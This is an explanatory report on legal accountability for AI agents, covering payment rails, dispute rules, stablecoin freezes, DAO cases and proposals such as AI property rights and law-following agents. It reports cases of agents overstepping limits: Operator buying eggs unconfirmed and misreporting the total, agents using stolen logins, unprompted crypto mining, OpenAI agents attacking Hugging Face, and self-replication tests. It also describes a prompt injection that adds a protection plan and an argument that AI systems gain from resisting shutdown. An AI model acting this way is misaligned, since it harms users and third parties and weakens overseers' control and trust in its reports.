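An investigator can trace an agent's account to a person only if each company in the chain keeps a record that leads to the next one, and keeps it long enough for the investigator to get it. The agent needs a credential that distinguishes it from its user, and someone must keep a record of its instructions as well as its actions. At least one company must also have verified the customer's identity, and that company must be in a country whose courts can order it to answer.

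If the furniture firm has dissolved, the trace still leads to it and its manager, but the manager may not be personally liable. The records may at least show the joinery whose software the agent used and which services are keeping the agent running. If a stranger runs an open-weight model on a rented server and logs in with stolen passwords, there may be no seller or model provider to ask. The trace then depends on the cloud company's customer file. The name in that file may be false, which would leave the customer's payment details as the best lead.

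## How do payment systems tie an agent's spending to a person?

Payment details can identify the person behind an agent because banks have to find out who their customers are before opening accounts. The bank can also stop the agent's spending by declining the card. However, software can hold and spend cryptocurrency without giving anyone a name.

### Why a card leads to a name

American banks check customers' identities largely because of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001). Under these know-your-customer rules, a bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, usually a Social Security number, and take reasonable steps to verify them. When the furniture firm opened its account, the bank also had to identify one person who ran the firm and anyone who owned a quarter or more of it. Banks must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the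 account closes, so a bank may still have them after the firm is gone.

An AI agent cannot pass these checks, so it has to spend from an account that a person or company opened. The account may not belong to the operator. If the agent's seller pays with cards in its own name and bills its customers later, the bank knows only the seller. Criminals also open accounts with stolen identities, and shops sell low-value gift cards for cash without asking who the buyer is.

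The bank that issued a card can decline a payment, freeze the card, and sometimes take back money a shop has already received. Bank transfers are harder to undo. A wire is normally final once the recipient's bank accepts it, so a sender who notices a mistake later may only be able to ask for the money back.

### One purchase, from approval to settlement

Suppose the office manager uses a shopping agent at home. She asks it to buy a cordless drill by Friday for no more than $150 and gives it her credit card. The company that runs the agent confirms with her bank that the card is hers. The card network then issues a *payment token*, a substitute card number that only this agent can use.

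The agent finds a drill for $140 at an online tool shop. The shop sends the token and the amount to its own bank, which passes them to the card network. The network matches the token to the real card and asks the manager's bank to approve the payment. Her bank checks that the account is open, that she has enough credit, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. This step, called authorization, takes a second or two. If the $150 limit is part of the token, a request for $230 will fail here. If the limit is only in her instructions to the agent, her bank doesn't know about it.

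The manager's bank usually settles with the shop's bank within a few days, and the shop receives the $140 minus perhaps $4 in fees. The manager pays her bank when the card bill arrives.

Fraud checks can also block legitimate purchases by agents. Many banks use a system called 3-D Secure, which analyzes up to 150 details about an online purchase, including the buyer's device and location. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that an agent looks suspicious because it connects from a data center and doesn't type like a person. The bank may then text the cardholder a code, and the purchase fails if nobody enters it.

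In this case the payment goes through, and the drill arrives on Thursday without a battery. The agent overlooked the words "tool only" in the listing.

### Who pays for the wrong drill

The sale probably binds the manager, because she told the agent to buy a drill and it stayed within her limit. But a cardholder can sometimes get money back through the bank even when the seller has a valid contract. Her chances of a refund depend on whether she used a debit or credit card.

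Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It protects a consumer against unauthorized transfers, which someone else makes without actual authority and without any benefit to her. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight disputed payments, says in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that she can lose at most $50 if she reports the problem within two business days and $500 if she reports it later. If she waits more than 60 days after her statement, she has no protection against further transfers.

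These limits probably won't help her with the drill, because she gave the agent her card. BankersOnline's *Unauthorized Authorized Debits* quotes the official comment on consumers who give a card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, who then exceeds their authority. The consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. She would therefore bear the $140, or the full $230 if the agent had ignored her limit.

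Lawyers disagree about whether this comment covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the question as largely settled and concludes that users are responsible whether they gave their credentials to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure and describes the rules as having "an uncertain application to agentic payments." The doubt comes partly from the word "person," which the regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines as a human being or an organization.

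An agent is neither a person nor an organization, but the company that runs it is an organization. If the manager ran the agent herself on her own computer, it would look like her tool, and the payment would be hers. She bears the loss either way, so Goodwin is probably right about the result. The result is harsh because a consumer who sets a careful limit gets no more protection than one who sets none.

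Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorized use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The manager's agent had actual authority to spend $140. It probably had apparent authority to spend $230, because she gave it a working card and the shop could not see the limit she had set.

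A cardholder can also create apparent authority by neglecting to read statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee fraudulently obtained a card on her boss's account. A federal appeals court held that the boss could be liable for charges she made after he had received statements and failed to examine them. A cardholder who ignores months of odd purchases by an AI agent might be liable on the same grounds.

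But Regulation Z also lets the manager dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If she sends the drill straight back, she can say she never accepted it. She has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to complain, and her bank must resolve the dispute within 90 days. The shop delivered what it had listed, so it ought to win, but Goodwin warns that merchants usually bear the loss in practice, and expects consumers who dislike what an agent chose to describe the problem as a failed delivery.

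### When a business pays

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure for transfers. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorized it. If the furniture firm's agent used the firm's login and approval code to send $2,400 to a fake supplier, the firm would probably lose the money.

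The $50 limit on unauthorized credit card use does cover businesses, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to give it up. If the purchasing agent had charged the $9,000 of timber to a credit card that the joinery kept on file with the wholesaler, the joinery would owe no more than $50, because it had given nobody authority to use the card. The wholesaler would probably lose the rest. The joinery would not have to prove that anybody was careless or find out whose agent had placed the order.

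British law puts more of the burden on payment companies, which usually cover losses from unauthorized payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But a payment counts as authorized if the customer consented in the way agreed with the payment company, so a British shopper whose agent bought the wrong drill might also have to pay. Chargeflow reports that the Treasury asked in July 2026 whether these rules should change for agents and had not published its response by November 16.

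### Chargebacks

Card networks have their own procedure, the *chargeback*, for taking a payment back from a merchant. The manager complains to her bank, which chooses a category such as fraud or "not as described" and sends the dispute through the network. The shop's bank takes the $140 from the shop, which can contest the chargeback by sending evidence such as the listing. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide.

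The existing dispute categories fit this case badly because the shop described the drill correctly and nobody stole the card. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* found no Visa or Mastercard category for an agent's mistakes, and no standard place in a dispute file for the agent's instructions.

Visa's October 24, 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what an agent provider does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction," as quoted by TinyFish. This helps the shop, but a card network's rules cannot take away the manager's rights under federal law.

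Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, said in June that the company would handle agent disputes by asking, as it usually does, whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. According to Global News, he thought this might change if both had done their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

In the drill case, the company running the agent could have made it read listings more carefully, but a chargeback moves money only between the cardholder's side and the shop's. Goodwin notes that a large merchant can use a contract to pass the loss to the agent company, while a small one often cannot. The manager could sue the agent company for exceeding her instructions, but hardly anyone would do that over $140.

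Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of liability among merchants, banks and agent platforms as largely unsettled, except in cases of plain fraud. A sensible starting point would be to make the agent platform refund any purchase that breaks an explicit limit, since it can easily check the price before paying. Ambiguous instructions are harder to handle, because a request for a "cordless drill" may or may not include a battery.

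### Operator and the $31 eggs

An agent has already made a purchase its user did not want. In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the grocery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. With delivery, other fees and a tip, the total was $31.43, but Operator told him it was $19.68.

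Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his credit card app. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI had also trained the agent to hand control back to the user whenever a site needed payment details, according to *Introducing Operator*. That did not help because Fowler's card was already stored in his Instacart account, and he had not realized that logging in also gave Operator access to the card.

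Fowler never told Operator to buy anything, so it had no actual authority. But there is a good case for apparent authority, because Instacart saw a customer log in and order eggs to his own address with his own card. He also received the eggs, so his bank would have had reasonable grounds to reject a claim of unauthorized use. The bank's alert was still a more accurate record of what he had spent than the agent's report.

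### How agent-payment schemes record consent

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026). Payment and technology companies are building schemes to record that authorization.

Most of the card schemes use tokens. Visa describes tokens tied to a specific agent that the consumer has approved, and separate identifiers for agent purchases so that banks can apply different fraud checks. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens and accepts only registered agents. Stripe, a payment processor, and OpenAI created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, whose Shared Payment Token works for only one merchant and one total, so a thief who copied a token issued to buy a drill couldn't use it at a jewelry shop.

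A token limits what an agent can spend, but it may not show what the agent's user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of consent. FBT Gibbons describes an intent mandate, which records the shopper's instructions, and a cart mandate, which records the purchase. The manager's intent mandate might permit the agent to buy a cordless drill for up to $150 by Friday, and the cart mandate would list a $140 drill without a battery.

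Anyone comparing the two could see that the agent had kept to her limit, but not whether she expected a battery, because she never said. Mandates are more useful when somebody tampers with a purchase. If hidden text on a supplier's page made the furniture firm's agent add a $350 protection plan, the cart would no longer match the firm's signed instructions.

Mastercard and Google announced a similar record called Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It links the user's identity and instructions to what the agent did, and lets the parties disclose only the details a dispute requires. Visa uses passkeys, which people typically unlock with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa says that in its trials of agent payments, the passkeys connected each payment to "a verified user and their explicit instruction."

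On November 13, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet for agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that asks the user to consent to each purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. This creates a record of what the user allowed. Fowler could have refused the eggs if Operator had needed this approval. After the approval, the network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiration date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

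Having to approve each purchase makes an agent less convenient, and OpenAI expects users eventually to set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead. The records will then contain less evidence about any particular purchase.

Visa also sets rules for the companies that provide agents. They must register with the network, verify the user's identity before storing a card, and act only within criteria the cardholder has set. Instructions must have an expiration date, and the provider must keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider, which would stop its agents from paying through the network.

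Use of these schemes is growing from a small base. In December 2025, Visa reported only hundreds of real agent purchases in controlled pilots. By October 2026, it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only American subscribers to its Pro plan can use its wallet.

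eMarketer's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* forecast in June that AI platforms would bring in more than $20 billion of American online sales this year. That figure is a poor measure of how much agents spend, because eMarketer also found that shopping done fully by agents was still largely unavailable to consumers.

The European Commission wants to give users a legal right to choose how much an agent can do alone. Under the Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on November 11, 2026, a consumer could choose whether an agent must ask for confirmation before every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. An agent's provider would always need the consumer's confirmation if it had a conflict of interest, for instance because a merchant was paying it. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have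 to approve the proposal.

### Wallets that need no name

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval. The wallet is essentially a private key that signs payments from a matching public address, much as companies use private keys to sign their agents' web requests. The blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, accepts a payment if the signature is valid, regardless of who or what signed it.

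The main payment scheme for agents with such wallets is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required," a reply that the web's designers reserved for payments decades ago but sites rarely used. Suppose the purchasing agent wants a timber price list that costs two cents. The agent requests the page, and the site replies with the 402 code, the price and an address to pay. The agent signs a two-cent payment and resends the request with the signature attached. The site, or a company working for it, checks the signature and records the payment on the blockchain, and the agent gets the price list.

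The scheme doesn't require a person to open an account or enter a card number. It also makes two-cent purchases practical, since a typical card fee would be many times larger than the purchase. An operator can put only $50 in the agent's wallet, so a malfunctioning agent can't spend more than that from it.

But x402 has no chargebacks. FBT Gibbons points out that neither the buyer nor a bank has a right to reverse a payment, and that card protections do not apply. If the manager's agent had bought the drill this way, she would have had to ask the shop for a refund. The joinery would be worse off if an agent found the joinery's private key in the spreadsheet, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like the owner's.

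Investigators can often trace a cryptocurrency wallet to a person even if the wallet has no name attached. Most people get their first coins from an exchange, which in the United States and Europe must check its customers' identities. Since the blockchain is public, investigators can follow the coins between wallets until they reach an exchange, then ask a court to order the exchange to name its customer. This works much less well if the agent earned its coins from other agents or stole them, and spends them with suppliers that accept coins, because there may be no company in the chain that asked for a name, even though every payment is visible.

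### How issuers freeze stablecoins

Agents using x402 usually pay in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed value, typically one dollar. The software behind the largest stablecoins lets the issuer add an address to a blocklist. The coins stay visible at that address, but the software rejects any attempt to move them. The issuer can block an address without knowing the owner's name or private key.

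In November 2023, Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $225 million of its coins after an investigation with American authorities into romance and investment scams. The holders controlled the wallets themselves, so no exchange could have frozen the coins. In June 2025, the Justice Department asked a court to order the money forfeited so that the department could return it to victims.

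Freezing stablecoins is a poor substitute for a chargeback. FBT Gibbons notes that most issuers act only on a request from a government or the police, and that consumers usually have no standard way to ask for a freeze. The issuer also has to act before the coins move. An agent could avoid a freeze by exchanging its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer that can block an address.

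### The GENIUS Act and European rules

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets federal rules for stablecoins and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Only approved issuers will be allowed to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They must back their coins one-to-one with safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, and publish the details monthly. They must also identify their own customers and be able to freeze or destroy coins when a lawful order requires it. Exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's coins only if that issuer can and does obey such orders.

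A stablecoin issuer's customers are mainly those who buy coins from it or redeem them. The act does not require anyone who receives coins in a private wallet to register, so an agent can still hold stablecoins without an identity check. The act also gives consumers no equivalent of the dispute rights in Regulation E.

Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, only a bank or a licensed electronic-money company may issue a coin tied to a single currency, and it must redeem the coin at face value on request. Since December 2024, a separate regulation has required exchanges to send the payer's and recipient's names with customers' transfers. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet they claim to own, the exchange must check that they own it.

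From July 2027, EU law will also bar exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts, but it will not ban private wallets. Direct payments between agents would therefore remain outside the identity checks in Europe too, unless one of the agents used an exchange.

These laws require identity checks where coins are exchanged for ordinary money. This is sensible, because anyone can write wallet software, so a rule requiring checks on every wallet would be very hard to enforce. The laws will become less effective if agents can buy more of what they need, especially computing power, directly with coins. Legislators could respond by requiring cloud companies that accept coins to identify their customers.

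### What each payment rail needs

A card payment can be traced to a person only if the issuing bank has verified its customer and somebody can connect the agent's token to that customer's account. Resolving a dispute also takes a record of what the user authorized, which the agent's provider usually holds. Bank transfers need the same identity checks, but they are hard to reverse, so they depend much more on a limit or a second approval before the money leaves.

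A stablecoin payment can be traced to a person only if the coins pass through an exchange or another company that checked its customer's identity. Stopping a payment requires a legal order that applies to the issuer, and the issuer must be able to freeze the coins before the agent spends them.

If the furniture firm has dissolved and its agent is still ordering hinges, the bank can block the card without finding the manager. If the manager had given the agent a stablecoin wallet, the issuer could freeze the wallet's address, but the agent could create another address and receive new coins there. If the wallet held bitcoin, which has no issuer, the agent could keep paying until the money ran out or suppliers refused to take it.

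## What can be enforced when no responsible person can be found or made to pay?

The furniture firm is an easy defendant because the joinery can find it, sue it and collect $9,000 from it, and the office manager can switch the agent off. Courts have long dealt with defendants who live abroad, have no money or hide their names. How courts handle these defendants is the best guide to what the law could do about an agent with no responsible principal.

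### When the developer is abroad

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer is a foreign company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States. An American court could probably claim jurisdiction, because the company sold the agent to American customers. But the joinery would have to deliver the court papers abroad, which can take months, and then persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Few businesses would do this to recover $9,000, especially since the United States has no general treaty that obliges other countries to enforce its judgments.

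The Senate's product liability bill, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would make it easier to deliver court papers to foreign developers. It would require them to name a representative to accept the papers before offering an AI system in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these representatives and could ask a court to bar developers without one from deploying their systems.

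A representative's only job is to receive legal papers for the developer, so having one makes the developer easier to sue but no easier to collect money from. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further by letting an injured person claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

A foreign developer that ignores American judgments might also ignore an order not to deploy. The government would then need help from app stores, cloud hosts and card networks, but they could do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

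The bill also lets the joinery sue the furniture firm, because an operator can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The firm would owe the $9,000 and could then try to recover it from the developer, but it would face the same obstacle as the joinery. This is hard on a small firm that may not have been careless, but it gives businesses a reason to buy agents from developers with assets in the United States.

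### When the defendant cannot pay

Suppose a consultant runs an agent through a company whose only asset is $20,000 in the bank. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of destroying $1 million worth of other people's property. For $2,000 a year, the consultant could add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall from $10,000 a year to $1,000, so the safeguards are well worth buying.

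But the company cannot lose more than $20,000. Its own expected loss is $200 a year without the safeguards and $20 with them, so it would spend $2,000 to save $180, even though the safeguards would prevent $9,000 of expected harm. The threat of a lawsuit would make the safeguards worthwhile for the company only if it had about $222,000 to lose. A larger award would not help, because even a $10 million judgment would cost the company only $20,000.

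Company law makes it easy to leave no one who can be made to pay, since the owners of a company generally do not owe its debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, who sued the owner personally. The state's highest court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough by itself to make him liable. Someone with fifty AI agents could likewise put each one in its own company with $500.

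### What insurers exclude and cover

An insurer can pay a judgment that its customer cannot, but American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for the industry. According to the law firm Fenwick, in January 2026 ISO introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026).

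The ISO exclusion is optional, as Jones Day (2026) notes, but the insurer Berkley has written its own exclusion and labeled it "absolute." Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers now define generative AI to include autonomous agents. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly in most kinds of policy, but says the extent will not be clear until customers renew.

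The exclusions would matter most if an agent injured somebody or damaged property. The joinery's loss was purely financial, so the furniture firm's general liability policy probably would not have covered it anyway. Jones Day says cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses, such as business interruption after a logistics platform fails. Fenwick compares the change to insurers' treatment of hacking, which they first covered under policies that did not mention it, then excluded, and finally insured separately.

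Insurers already sell separate AI policies. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) announced cover of up to $25 million per organization, which extends to autonomous agents. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle* describes a combined product that adds $10 million of cyber cover. These limits are ample for an eight-person furniture firm but small for a developer whose agents could all make the same mistake on the same day.

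Insurers also have trouble deciding what to charge. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives two reasons: agents leave thin records, and they may behave differently in the same situation. Courts also have not decided whether an operator is liable in tort for harm its agent causes when nobody was careless, so an insurer has to estimate both how often agents will cause harm and how often its customers will have to pay for it. Li, an actuary, is too optimistic about torts in considering it settled that an agent's actions are attributed to its owner.

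### When nobody knows who is behind the software

Courts have come closest to judging ownerless software in cases about decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that manages software on a blockchain, usually by voting with digital tokens. Its members may be anonymous, and many DAOs have never registered as companies.

In August 2021 a company called bZeroX handed control of its cryptocurrency trading platform to a group later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the founders thought this would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The platform kept offering bets with borrowed money without registering or checking its customers' identities. In September 2022 the CFTC sued the DAO itself.

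In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who act together without forming a company, and therefore a "person" under the statute. He reasoned that the token holders controlled the platform because they could vote to change the code, suspend trading or decide where payments went. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

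Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests that anyone who did might have revealed that they were a member. A fine is hard to collect from anonymous members who stay away. Orrick also ordered the DAO's website shut down, which he thought "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect." The companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name were easy to find, unlike the token holders, and according to the CFTC (2023), this part of the order extended to them.

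In a later case, a court considered the argument that nobody is behind the software. Lido DAO runs a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and uses it to help verify transactions, which earns them rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and four of its investors for selling unregistered securities. A company appearing on Lido's behalf argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports.

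In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because Samuels alleged that Lido made decisions by vote, had a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. If so, Lido was plausibly a general partnership, which people can form without signing anything or even meaning to. Each general partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. Chhabria let the claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in managing Lido or planned to. He dismissed the claims against the fourth firm because Samuels had not alleged that it took part.

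These rulings are weaker precedents than they may appear. Ooki DAO lost by default, and Chhabria decided only that Samuels had alleged enough to continue. Another California judge let claims against token holders proceed in a lawsuit over a theft from the platform that became Ooki, but that ruling also came before any trial, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023). As of September 2025, no court had ruled on whether a DAO could sue or be sued in a case where the DAO itself took part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025).

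Even so, the reasoning would apply to some AI agents. If three friends each put $5,000 into an agent that trades timber online and agreed to share the profits, a court could treat them as general partners and make any one of them pay the joinery's whole $9,000. But if one person set up the agent alone and told nobody, there would be no votes, treasury or employees to show who it was.

### When nobody can stop the software

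Tornado Cash is a set of blockchain programs that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Its developers were known, but in 2020 they permanently gave up the power to change or remove the main programs, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.

In 2022 the Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The law Treasury relied on lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The judges reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that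 nobody could own the Tornado Cash programs at issue because nobody could alter them or keep anyone else from using them.

The judges also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the programs and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. In March 2025 the government told a court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025).

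The decision does not protect all software described as decentralized. The law firm BCLP thinks the decision's reasoning would not apply to the many DAOs that keep some control over their networks. The decision also left prosecutors free to pursue the developers. The IRS announced in *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) that a jury had convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run a business that transferred over $1 billion in criminal funds.

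The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a second trial on those charges will begin on April 26, 2027, and that the judge had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. Even if prosecutors win, Storm could not obey an order to switch off the main programs. Punishing developers may discourage others from releasing software that nobody can stop, but it does not stop software already running.

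An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Thousands of independent computers around the world keep a blockchain program available, and its users pay for each transaction. A capable agent needs a particular computer with a lot of memory. A court can order that computer's owner to turn it off, or the police can seize it, without deciding whether anyone owns the agent. *Van Loon* would be a bigger obstacle if agents could spread their work across many computers whose owners didn't know what was running on them.

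### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can already get most of the benefits of legal personality by running a company. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers money to the company and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property, make contracts and be sued, but the program now makes its decisions.

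Under the uniform LLC act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act lists the rules an agreement may not change and this one is not on the list. If a court disagreed, the founder could try setting up two companies, each the other's only member.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that Bayern misreads the statutes, because their drafters expected people to be behind every LLC. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, finds Bayern's argument convincing but warns in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by software could suit criminals and terrorists. States might not forbid such companies, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. No court appears to have decided who is right.

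Scherer's reading is closer to what legislators probably wanted, but LoPucki identifies the more practical problem. State officials who register companies do not usually check who makes the decisions, so an LLC run by software could operate for years before anyone challenged it. It would have more trouble opening a bank account, since the bank must identify a person who runs the company. If the founder gave their own name, the bank could ask them about the agent. If the founder paid a stranger to pose as the manager, both might be guilty of fraud.

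The joinery would still be better off suing a company without members than having no company to sue. The company would be listed in a public register and have an address for court papers, and perhaps some money. But the joinery could not threaten the company's managers with prison, and if the company's account were empty, the joinery would have nobody to ask for help.

### Has anyone found an ownerless agent?

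An agent that kept itself going without a person would have to earn money, rent computers and recover from failures. Researchers have tested these abilities mostly in simulations. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering several of them. The models tested could rent computing from cloud companies, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set themselves up to run reliably for long. In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its tests of self-replication had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

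The evidence on whether agents can earn money is more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money. A second attempt with newer models did much better, though people still stocked the shelves and could still talk the agents into bad deals. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent had begun using their computers and electricity to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had told it to.

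OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. They still had an owner, because they depended on OpenAI's model and computers and stopped when OpenAI shut the tests down.

Agents that look independent usually have people behind them. Li reports that Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans can only read, had more than 2.8 million registered agents by early March 2026. The security firm Wiz examined an exposed database in the site's first days and found only about 17,000 people behind some 1.5 million agents.

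There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent supporting itself with no person or company in control of it. But such an agent could go unnoticed, because it would look like an ordinary customer who paid on time. Agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them or gone out of business may already be common. Older software has done the same. The Conficker worm, which spread in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, long after its makers had stopped using it.

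### Letting agents own property

If nobody else can pay for an agent's wrongs, the law could let the agent pay. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Their main concern is conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. If people can shut down or retrain an AI system whenever they like, it gains nothing from keeping the peace and may do better by attacking first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to attack first too. Letting the system own property and trade would give both sides something to lose from a fight.

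If the purchasing agent owned property, the joinery would also have something to claim. An agent with $50,000 of its own would have $41,000 left after paying the $9,000. Because paying would leave it less for whatever it was trying to do, an agent that plans ahead would have a reason not to use strangers' passwords.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest a more limited version in *How to Count AIs*. An AI system would run an "algorithmic corporation" owned by people. The corporation would be registered and could make contracts and be sued. Any agent using the corporation's money could lose it for all of them, so agents would have a reason to keep out others that might misbehave. This helps with deciding which of thousands of identical copies to hold responsible, a problem that other schemes leave unsolved.

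The threat of losing property deters an agent only if the agent will need money later. A judgment may not deter an agent that is about to finish its task or that can first move its money to a copy of itself. People could also use artificial legal persons to avoid their own liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. The consultant with $20,000 could give the agent $500 and tell the joinery to sue the agent. A legislature could prevent this by keeping operators liable as well, but then legal personality would add little except where the operator had vanished.

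Idaho and other states have passed laws that deny AI legal personality, but these laws may not stop people from owning a company that follows a program's decisions, because the company, not the program, is the legal person. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

Bans like these keep companies from blaming a legal person they created themselves, but they do not give victims a human to sue. For now, the law could require agents that spend money to operate through a registered, insured company with human owners. This would give victims most of the benefit of legal personality for agents without giving software any rights.

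### Agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even if their principals order them to. The law would place duties directly on agents without making them legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen," which break the law for their principals whenever it is useful and they can get away with it. They worry most about henchmen working for governments, because human officials can, and often do, refuse illegal orders.

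Unlike the other remedies, this one takes effect before any harm occurs and does not depend on finding a defendant. An agent that refuses to use a stranger's login protects the joinery even if the furniture firm no longer exists.

It is hard to build, though. Whether using the joinery's login was illegal depends on facts the agent may not have, such as whether the two firms had agreed to share an account. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be little use to customers. Developers would also have to choose which countries' laws an agent obeys, and some countries have laws that nobody should help to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their proposal to the most important laws partly for reasons like these.

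An agent can also know the law and still break it. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but the attack went ahead. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore the law. Designing agents to follow the law would therefore help most in preventing accidents by ordinary companies' agents, and would do much less to stop people who want an agent to break the law for them.

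### Compulsory insurance

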